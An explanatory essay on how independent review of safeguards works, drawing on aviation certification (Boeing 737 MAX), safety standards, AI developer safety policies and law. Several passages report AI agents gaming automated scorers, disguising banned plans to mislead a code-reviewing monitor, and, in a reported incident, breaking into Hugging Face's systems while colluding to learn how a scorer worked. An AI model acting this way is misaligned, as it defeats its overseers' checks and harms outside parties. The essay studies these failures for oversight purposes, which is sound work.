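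The researchers chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and they hid one additional benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. The improvements were partial. In two runs on the tendency to give in to users, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

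Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' figures was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor also read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected the method if they differed. Treating the description as a claim to check is a sensible defence against anchoring on it. This defence was needed, because a later scan found that eight methods involved attempts to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan.

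The scan flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so any form of cheating that this model fails to recognise would be missing from the 2.4%. The hidden benchmarks are better protection, because agents would have struggled to fake an improvement on benchmarks they had never seen. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring.

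### Research without a fixed score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 in model credit, plus computing time for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

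The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers drew conclusions that did not follow from the evidence and presented small, unconvincing experiments as substantial findings. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

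The agents had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but nobody required the agents to fix them. The agents mostly added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. A safeguard review can fail in the same way if the author is allowed to answer an objection with a comment in the code instead of fixing the problem.

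We also can't tell whether these AI reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones, because none of the papers they reviewed was good. A reviewer that rejects everything would be right about every bad paper.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones, which helps explain the different outcomes. Experts can reliably agree on whether the answer to a crisp task is right, as with a mathematical proof. They can't reliably agree on fuzzy tasks, and on some of these human judgement is systematically wrong. Raising a benchmark score is fairly crisp, but deciding whether the benchmark measures safety, or whether all the evidence together justifies releasing a model, is fuzzy.

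Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, expect AI errors on fuzzy tasks to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And if many agents share weights and training data, the same error may appear throughout a large body of studies. This is an argument about future research programmes, not a measurement, but the studies of AI judges support the part about shared errors.

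### When an AI review adds evidence

An AI review is most useful when it finds a fault that somebody can confirm. If the reviewer produces an email that contains a customer record and gets past the monitor, the owner can confirm the fault by running the email through the monitor herself. It then doesn't matter how similar the reviewer is to the author or what the reviewer had read beforehand.

A reviewing model's approval is weaker evidence than a fault it finds, and the approval's value depends on how many faults the model usually catches. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is useful, because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs. But engineers had written that code, and the reviewer could catch a smaller share of the bugs in code that Claude wrote.

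Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patches to the purchasing agent contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer catches a third of these and never raises a false alarm. It will reject 33 patches and approve 967, of which 67 are faulty. An approved patch therefore has about a 7% chance of containing a serious fault, compared with 10% before review. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce this to just under 5% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 7% if it missed exactly the same faults. A real second reviewer will probably fall somewhere between.

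An AI reviewer can be worth using even if it catches only a modest share of faults, because it is cheap to run. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. An AI reviewer could test the monitor with thousands of differently worded emails, which no person would have the patience to do. Testing that many emails helps find faults that occur in rare cases, but it helps much less with a mistaken idea of what a customer record is.

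The purchasing agent's builder should therefore choose a reviewer from a different model family and give it the office's requirement in the owner's words, without the author's explanation. As with blind re-checks of self-modifying systems, the author shouldn't know which cases the reviewer will try. The builder can estimate the reviewer's catch rate by planting known faults, such as by deleting a rule from a copy of the monitor. If the reviewer misses most of them, its approval deserves little trust. A good score applies only to the kinds of fault the builder thought to plant, so the owner should plant some of her own.

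## What makes an outside review independent?

A reviewer from a different model family or company is less likely to repeat the builder's mistakes. Independence also depends on who decides what the reviewer may examine, who hears the findings, and who pays for the work. If the builder controls all three, the office may never learn of a fault that a capable reviewer finds in the purchasing agent's spending cap.

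### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from an international engineering body, separates three kinds of independence. Reviewers are technically independent if they did not help develop the system and they work out for themselves what it needs to do, preferably with their own tools. This protects against shared misunderstandings, such as the belief that spending means only card charges.

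Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation, choose which parts of the system to examine and how, and can report what they find without the developers' permission. Without it, developers can steer a review away from parts they don't want examined or withhold the results. Financial independence means that somebody other than the developers controls the reviewers' budget, so the developers can't end an unwelcome review by cutting its funding.

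A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. A consultant the builder hires to attack the spending cap may share none of the builder's assumptions, but the builder can cancel the contract. The office's bookkeeper doesn't depend on the builder for her job, but if she learns about the cap only from the builder's description, she may adopt the builder's idea of what counts as spending. The hospital physicist who reproduced the Therac-25's fault at Tyler had all three kinds, since he didn't work for the manufacturer or need its permission to try.

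### How standards scale independence with danger

Full independence is expensive, so safety standards require more of it where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, and each step up allows a tenth as many dangerous failures. At level 1, an independent person may assess whether the function is safe enough. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter choice applies if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs.

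DO-178C, the main standard for software in commercial aircraft, lists objectives that developers must meet, such as checking that the code fulfils its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author of an item must check it. The number of objectives with this rule depends on the worst effect that a software failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Share |
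|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 42% |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 26% |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | – |

Level A of DO-178C has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives must be checked by someone other than the person who did the work. The checker may still be a colleague at the same company, so DO-178C mainly provides technical independence and leaves the other two kinds to the regulator.

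Both standards also rely on a rating of how dangerous a failure would be, which the builder usually proposes. If the builder underestimates a danger, the part of the system that poses it therefore gets a weaker review than it needs.

### NASA's separate reviewers

NASA's independent verification and validation programme comes close to the full IEEE model. NASA set it up in 1993, after inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger recommended more independent checking of software. The reviewers work from their own facility in West Virginia, and the agency's safety office funds them, so a project manager who dislikes their findings can't save money by dismissing the reviewers.

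The effect of such a programme is hard to measure. Suppose the reviewers report 50 faults, and the developers' own later tests would have caught 45 of them. The review then prevented five faults from reaching the mission and made the other 45 cheaper to repair. A count of reported faults doesn't show how many belong in each group, because nobody runs the same project again without the reviewers. Planting known faults, as the purchasing agent's builder might do, would at least show what share of them the reviewers catch.

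### A regulator that borrows the builder's staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an outside reviewer with legal power to refuse, because an airliner can't enter service in the United States until the FAA certifies its design. But US law lets the FAA delegate certification work, including examination, testing and inspection, to qualified private persons. At Boeing these are mostly Boeing employees, who judge on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs comply with FAA rules.

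The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, shows how this arrangement can fail. Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Two inquiries examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in detail. A team of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, led by a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review, but the FAA members of the team had taken no part in certifying the aircraft. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing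 on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its language is much harsher, but it quotes internal documents that the technical team did not discuss.

### What MCAS did with one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it handle differently when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

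Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight while the pilots fought it, and four times on the Ethiopian flight.

The same Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed a day earlier. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know.

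When two sensors disagree, software can't identify which one is wrong, but it can detect the disagreement and switch itself off. Boeing could easily have used this failsafe, because its own analysis rated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no comparison between sensors and no limit on MCAS that matched the danger. The redesigned version compares both sensors and acts only once per event.

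The rules also did not cover the sensors. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer must assess each change and the areas that the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so neither requirement applied. Because the sensors could still affect MCAS, the review recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change". The purchasing agent's cap had the same weakness, since it relied on a log that a patch delayed.

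### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

MCAS began as a fairly mild function for tight turns at high speed, and Boeing had already used a version on a military tanker. During flight tests of the MAX, Boeing found unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed and extended MCAS to cover it. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so one activation could now move it by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 before.

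The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced MCAS through successive revisions of its software requirements. Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing considered a new assessment unnecessary because it had judged high speed to be the critical case.

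A similar shortcut hid the danger of a single faulty sensor. When Boeing analyzed combined failures, it rated what it took to be the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives false readings. That case already counted as catastrophic before MCAS existed, so adding MCAS couldn't make the rating any worse, and Boeing did not update the analysis. But one sensor giving false readings is much more likely than two sensors failing at once, and MCAS had made that single failure far more dangerous.

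A hazardous failure of MCAS had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing reached this figure partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. This allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of one in 10,000, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help choose test flights and that Boeing had misused it.

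### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied mainly on the pilot to correct a false activation of MCAS. Under FAA guidance, test pilots should allow one second to recognise a fault and three more to begin responding, and Boeing assumed that airline crews would also respond within those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to correct.

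The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies that supported a four-second response time and found none. The three-second allowance goes back to guidance from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots found much slower responses, even when the pilots expected the fault. On the fatal flights, the false readings also set off several other warnings at once.

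In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. MCAS's full 2.5-degree movement takes about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot that slow would face all of it. The test took place more than three years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which made a movement that large possible.

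Boeing also assumed that pilots would restore the stabiliser's position after each activation, which would make repeated activations no worse than one. That assumption is reasonable for a crew who know what is moving the stabiliser, but Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual.

### What the regulator did not hear

Boeing had commercial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might require more certification work and training. The House Committee on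 Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved the more powerful low-speed design of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it drop MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. One of the managers, the chief project engineer, later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly.

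At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. No rule required Boeing to disclose it.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing's descriptions of it were scattered across many documents and went to separate groups of officials. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is a judgement about something that didn't happen, but the team supports it by pointing out that MCAS used the stabiliser in an unusual way that the regulations had not anticipated.

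### Which kind of independence was missing

The representatives had the technical ability to find the faults behind both crashes, and they did so more than two years before the first one. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about MCAS working against the pilot and about false sensor readings. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them.

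Boeing's representatives lacked managerial and financial independence. Boeing paid them and, in its procedures, instructed them to try to settle a problem inside the company before involving FAA specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but a reviewer who worries about reporting pressure is probably also slower to report a fault.

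Separating Boeing further from the FAA would not have corrected the four-second assumption about pilots' responses, because it came from the FAA's own guidance. Both organisations made the same mistake, just as two AI models can share a mistaken idea of what a customer record is. Correcting it required someone technically independent of both, such as the NASA researchers who had measured those responses.

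A regulator can also lose its managerial independence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents did not expect the agency to deal with safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report them.

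Whether anyone broke the rules is still disputed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) states that relying on one sensor violated an FAA requirement. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the case for reform is stronger, because an aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe.

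### The case for delegation

The FAA would find it hard to take all the work back from Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, compared with 45 in the FAA office that supervised it. Only 24 of those 45 were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. A government agency would struggle to hire 1,500 more specialists. If it did, many would come from Boeing, and their knowledge of the company's designs would gradually become outdated.

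Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend ending the practice. It held that extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. The safety record also supports this system. When the team reported, the world was averaging one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

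Flying became safer over the same decades that delegation expanded, so delegation can't have been disastrous on the whole. But those decades also brought better engines, collision warnings and flight simulators, so we can't tell from the trend whether closer supervision would have made flying safer still. We also can't learn much from an average over thousands of ordinary parts about how the system handles an unusual one.

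The more practical question is therefore which items the regulator should review itself. Other authorities publish criteria for this, which typically include how critical an item is, whether it is new, and what has gone wrong before. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because Boeing's tanker already had it, but the review team did, because the MAX version worked so differently. Reserving new items for the regulator would have failed here if Boeing had decided what was new.

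### Reform, and delegation in 2026

The FAA went beyond its usual process for the MCAS redesign, judging that an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts was necessary to evaluate it (*737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). In its list of safety issues, the FAA (2021) put MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first and its repeated commands second.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf and can fine a company that interferes with them. Before it delegates a finding of compliance for a critical design feature, the FAA must review the assumptions about how people will respond. This review targets errors like the four-second assumption, but it helps only if the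 FAA checks the assumptions against evidence rather than its own older guidance.

The representatives still lacked financial independence after the act, because Boeing remained their employer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against them, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs.

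Boeing still has delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The agency had separately taken over issuing the final certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This also lets the FAA compare what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's find on similar aircraft.

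### Does this practice transfer to AI?

Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, and later called for detailed written specifications of how AI systems should behave. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that those practices depend on something artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lack. By AGI he means AI that can do a capable person's work without supervision. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere, but he did not do that work himself.

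As Byrnes describes it, the engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and what heat, vibration and interference it will meet. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They then compare large amounts of test data with those predictions, because a device can pass a test and still behave unexpectedly. This approach suits a sensor, whose specification might give the quantity it measures, how often it reports and how much error is acceptable.

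Byrnes contrasts this with an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. The system would be valuable because it worked out what to do when nobody else knew. If people could write a specification complete enough to verify the system against, they would have no reason to build it.

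Byrnes argues that it is not enough for a specification to list what the system must not do, such as breaking the law. He says a capable system that obeys only the wording will find loopholes however long the list is. If the system obeys the spirit, a 300-page list adds nothing to the single instruction not to do bad things. In either case, he says, nobody knows how to build a system that reliably complies.

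This answer is strongest for broad prohibitions. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed to Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make them possible, without having to describe everything the system should do. A bank limit works this way, since it prevents payments above $100 without defining a good purchase. But the limit doesn't protect against a legal contract that proves ruinous, so this answer gets weaker as the system gains more powers.

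Another reader suggested first making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, as car makers do with components. Byrnes objects that reliability in one setting doesn't ensure it in another. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. Developers can test an AI system safely only in limited settings, and he expects the first real opportunity for AGI to seize lasting power to differ greatly from any of them. He also doesn't accept that gradual progress solves this, since a series of harmless small steps doesn't show that the next one will be harmless.

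### What remains useful without a full specification

Byrnes regards the practices of high-reliability engineering as the minimum for getting something to work the first time in a new situation. He thinks AI developers must find some equivalent, perhaps by specifying an AI system's motives instead of its actions, but he admits that he doesn't know how to do this.

The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that the contrast with aviation is less sharp than his examples imply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that an aircraft and its crew together form a complex system, in which small causes can have very large effects, even if the aircraft alone does not. Boeing could specify the stabiliser's speed to a hundredth of a degree per second, but not what a startled pilot would do. Aviation has therefore long had to assure the safety of systems that include a part nobody can fully specify. It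 has done this fairly well when somebody questioned the assumptions about that part, and very badly otherwise.

The builder of an AI system can write down each assumption a safeguard depends on and the evidence for it, then reopen the safety assessment whenever a change affects an assumption. For example, people can notice that the assessment of a purchasing agent's spending cap covers last month's version of the agent, even without a complete specification of the agent.

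Comparing predictions with measurements also helps when nobody fully understands the system. Suppose the builder predicts that the payment cap will block about 40 of 1,000 simulated orders, but it blocks 12. The test counts as a pass because no payment exceeded the limit, but the builder has misunderstood something, perhaps how many orders go out on invoice.

An independent review requires someone with the authority to stop the agent, but not a complete specification. For an agent that places orders on a company card, the office could pay the reviewer from its own budget, let her choose which orders to test, and have her report to the owner before the builder sees the results. She would still need the builder's help to understand the code. If the builder later wants to patch the agent, the office, not the builder, should decide whether the patch needs another review.

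## Who checks the safeguards of AI developers?

The office can hire its own reviewer for the purchasing agent, but not for the AI model the agent runs on. The developer keeps the model's weights, training records and many of its test results private, and does most of the checking itself. A large AI developer typically writes its own safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. The developer sets the thresholds for these abilities, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and publishes the result.

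The verdict often appears in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that system cards often give few details of how the company reached its results. Their readers are therefore much like the stranger who knows only that the purchasing agent's three safeguards passed their tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

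Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

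Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not resolve this uncertainty, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

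Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also adds Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them.

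Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credited Anthropic with improving its safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. But he said the company had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and had changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Other critics recalled employees telling them that the policy bound the company, although its text had always allowed for revision.

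Anthropic's reasons are plausible, since nobody can reliably apply a threshold if they can't tell whether a model has crossed it. But replacing the threshold with judgement gives more discretion to the company that wants to release the model. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so this doesn't replace a promise to pause.

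### Smaller changes to the policy

Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026 and lists the changes in each (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes gave outsiders more influence. Version 3.2, for example, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

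Other changes made the rules easier to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not always followed the policy in its first year. It had completed one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. It had also replaced an autonomy test that the policy specified, left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and not set a safety margin that the old policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules.

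A longer interval may well produce better tests, as Anthropic argued. But when a builder misses its own deadline and then extends it, later compliance is weaker evidence of improvement. Outsiders can at least see what happened here, because Anthropic published both the lapse and the change. A claim that a model complied with the policy is useful only if it specifies which version of the policy.

### An outside opinion on a Risk Report

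On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Its first Risk Report, published two weeks later, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the Risk Report using some information that Anthropic had not published. In its original review, METR found that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high.

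In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asked three questions about each major claim: whether the report explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. Asking them separately is useful because a reviewer may agree with a company for reasons the company never gave.

METR agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, so its reviews are not always unfavourable. But even after an unfavourable review, Anthropic decides whether to release the model. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, the policy required an outside review only in certain circumstances, which the company said did not yet apply to its models at the time.

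### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act's strictest checks cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. For most of these, the builder checks its own quality system and technical documents, then declares that its system complies, a procedure called internal control. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess certain biometric systems if the builder hasn't fully applied the official standards. Outside certifiers also assess the AI in some products they already had to certify, such as many medical devices.

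As of December 2026, none of these duties applied. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The builder must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which partly addresses the version problem, but changes that the builder planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk list. The Act treats the general-purpose models behind such agents separately. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators for these models but does not require them.

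California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The main argument for it is that companies have much of the expertise, and that legislators who act before they have good evidence may make ineffective rules permanent.

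SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's safety framework enforceable, but it lets the developer revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets the law's requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

| Arrangement | Who checks | With what access | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | The builder, and possibly a national authority later | The authority can demand documents and, if necessary, source code | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and fines |
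| EU notified body | An outside body, usually of the builder's choice | Documents and test data, and the model if necessary | No certificate, so the builder can't sell the system |
| California SB 53 | The developer, with state oversight | The state receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | Whatever the company agrees to give | No legal penalty |

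Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can miss a lot if a developer changes its rules quickly. Anthropic had four versions of its policy in force within about three months of early 2026, so an audit of one version would provide little evidence of compliance with the other three. The audits' value will also depend on what the auditor may see and what the developer must do about the findings.

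Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the auditors. SB 813 proposed private bodies, designated by the state's attorney general, that would certify AI developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself in court if its model caused harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors.

Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They say California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

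### The White House accord

US federal oversight is voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for the government to examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reported. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked the administration in September to publish the framework behind that process. Without the framework, outsiders can't judge what a completed federal review shows.

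On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but noted that it does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of scrutiny. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers if the accord required accredited auditors. The criticism is still correct, because a company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards and call the assessment independent.

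### Two investigations of one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and published its own report. It also let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

OpenAI's staff could draw on the company's records and their colleagues. The outside team consisted of two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, after their drafts raised questions about the data. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.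 They didn't have time to read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and acknowledged that those agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain much of what had happened but could not say whether the repairs would prevent it from happening again. After the Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, the FDA repeatedly sent back the manufacturer's repair plan.

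According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, an outside group, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. The two explanations call for different fixes, because protecting the answers would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer. METR also estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

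OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 of them word for word. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. A reviewer who depends on being invited back can face this pressure even if unpaid.

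### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment the same day. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, adds that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require such evaluators. Under such a law, a company could not dismiss its evaluators after an unwelcome finding.

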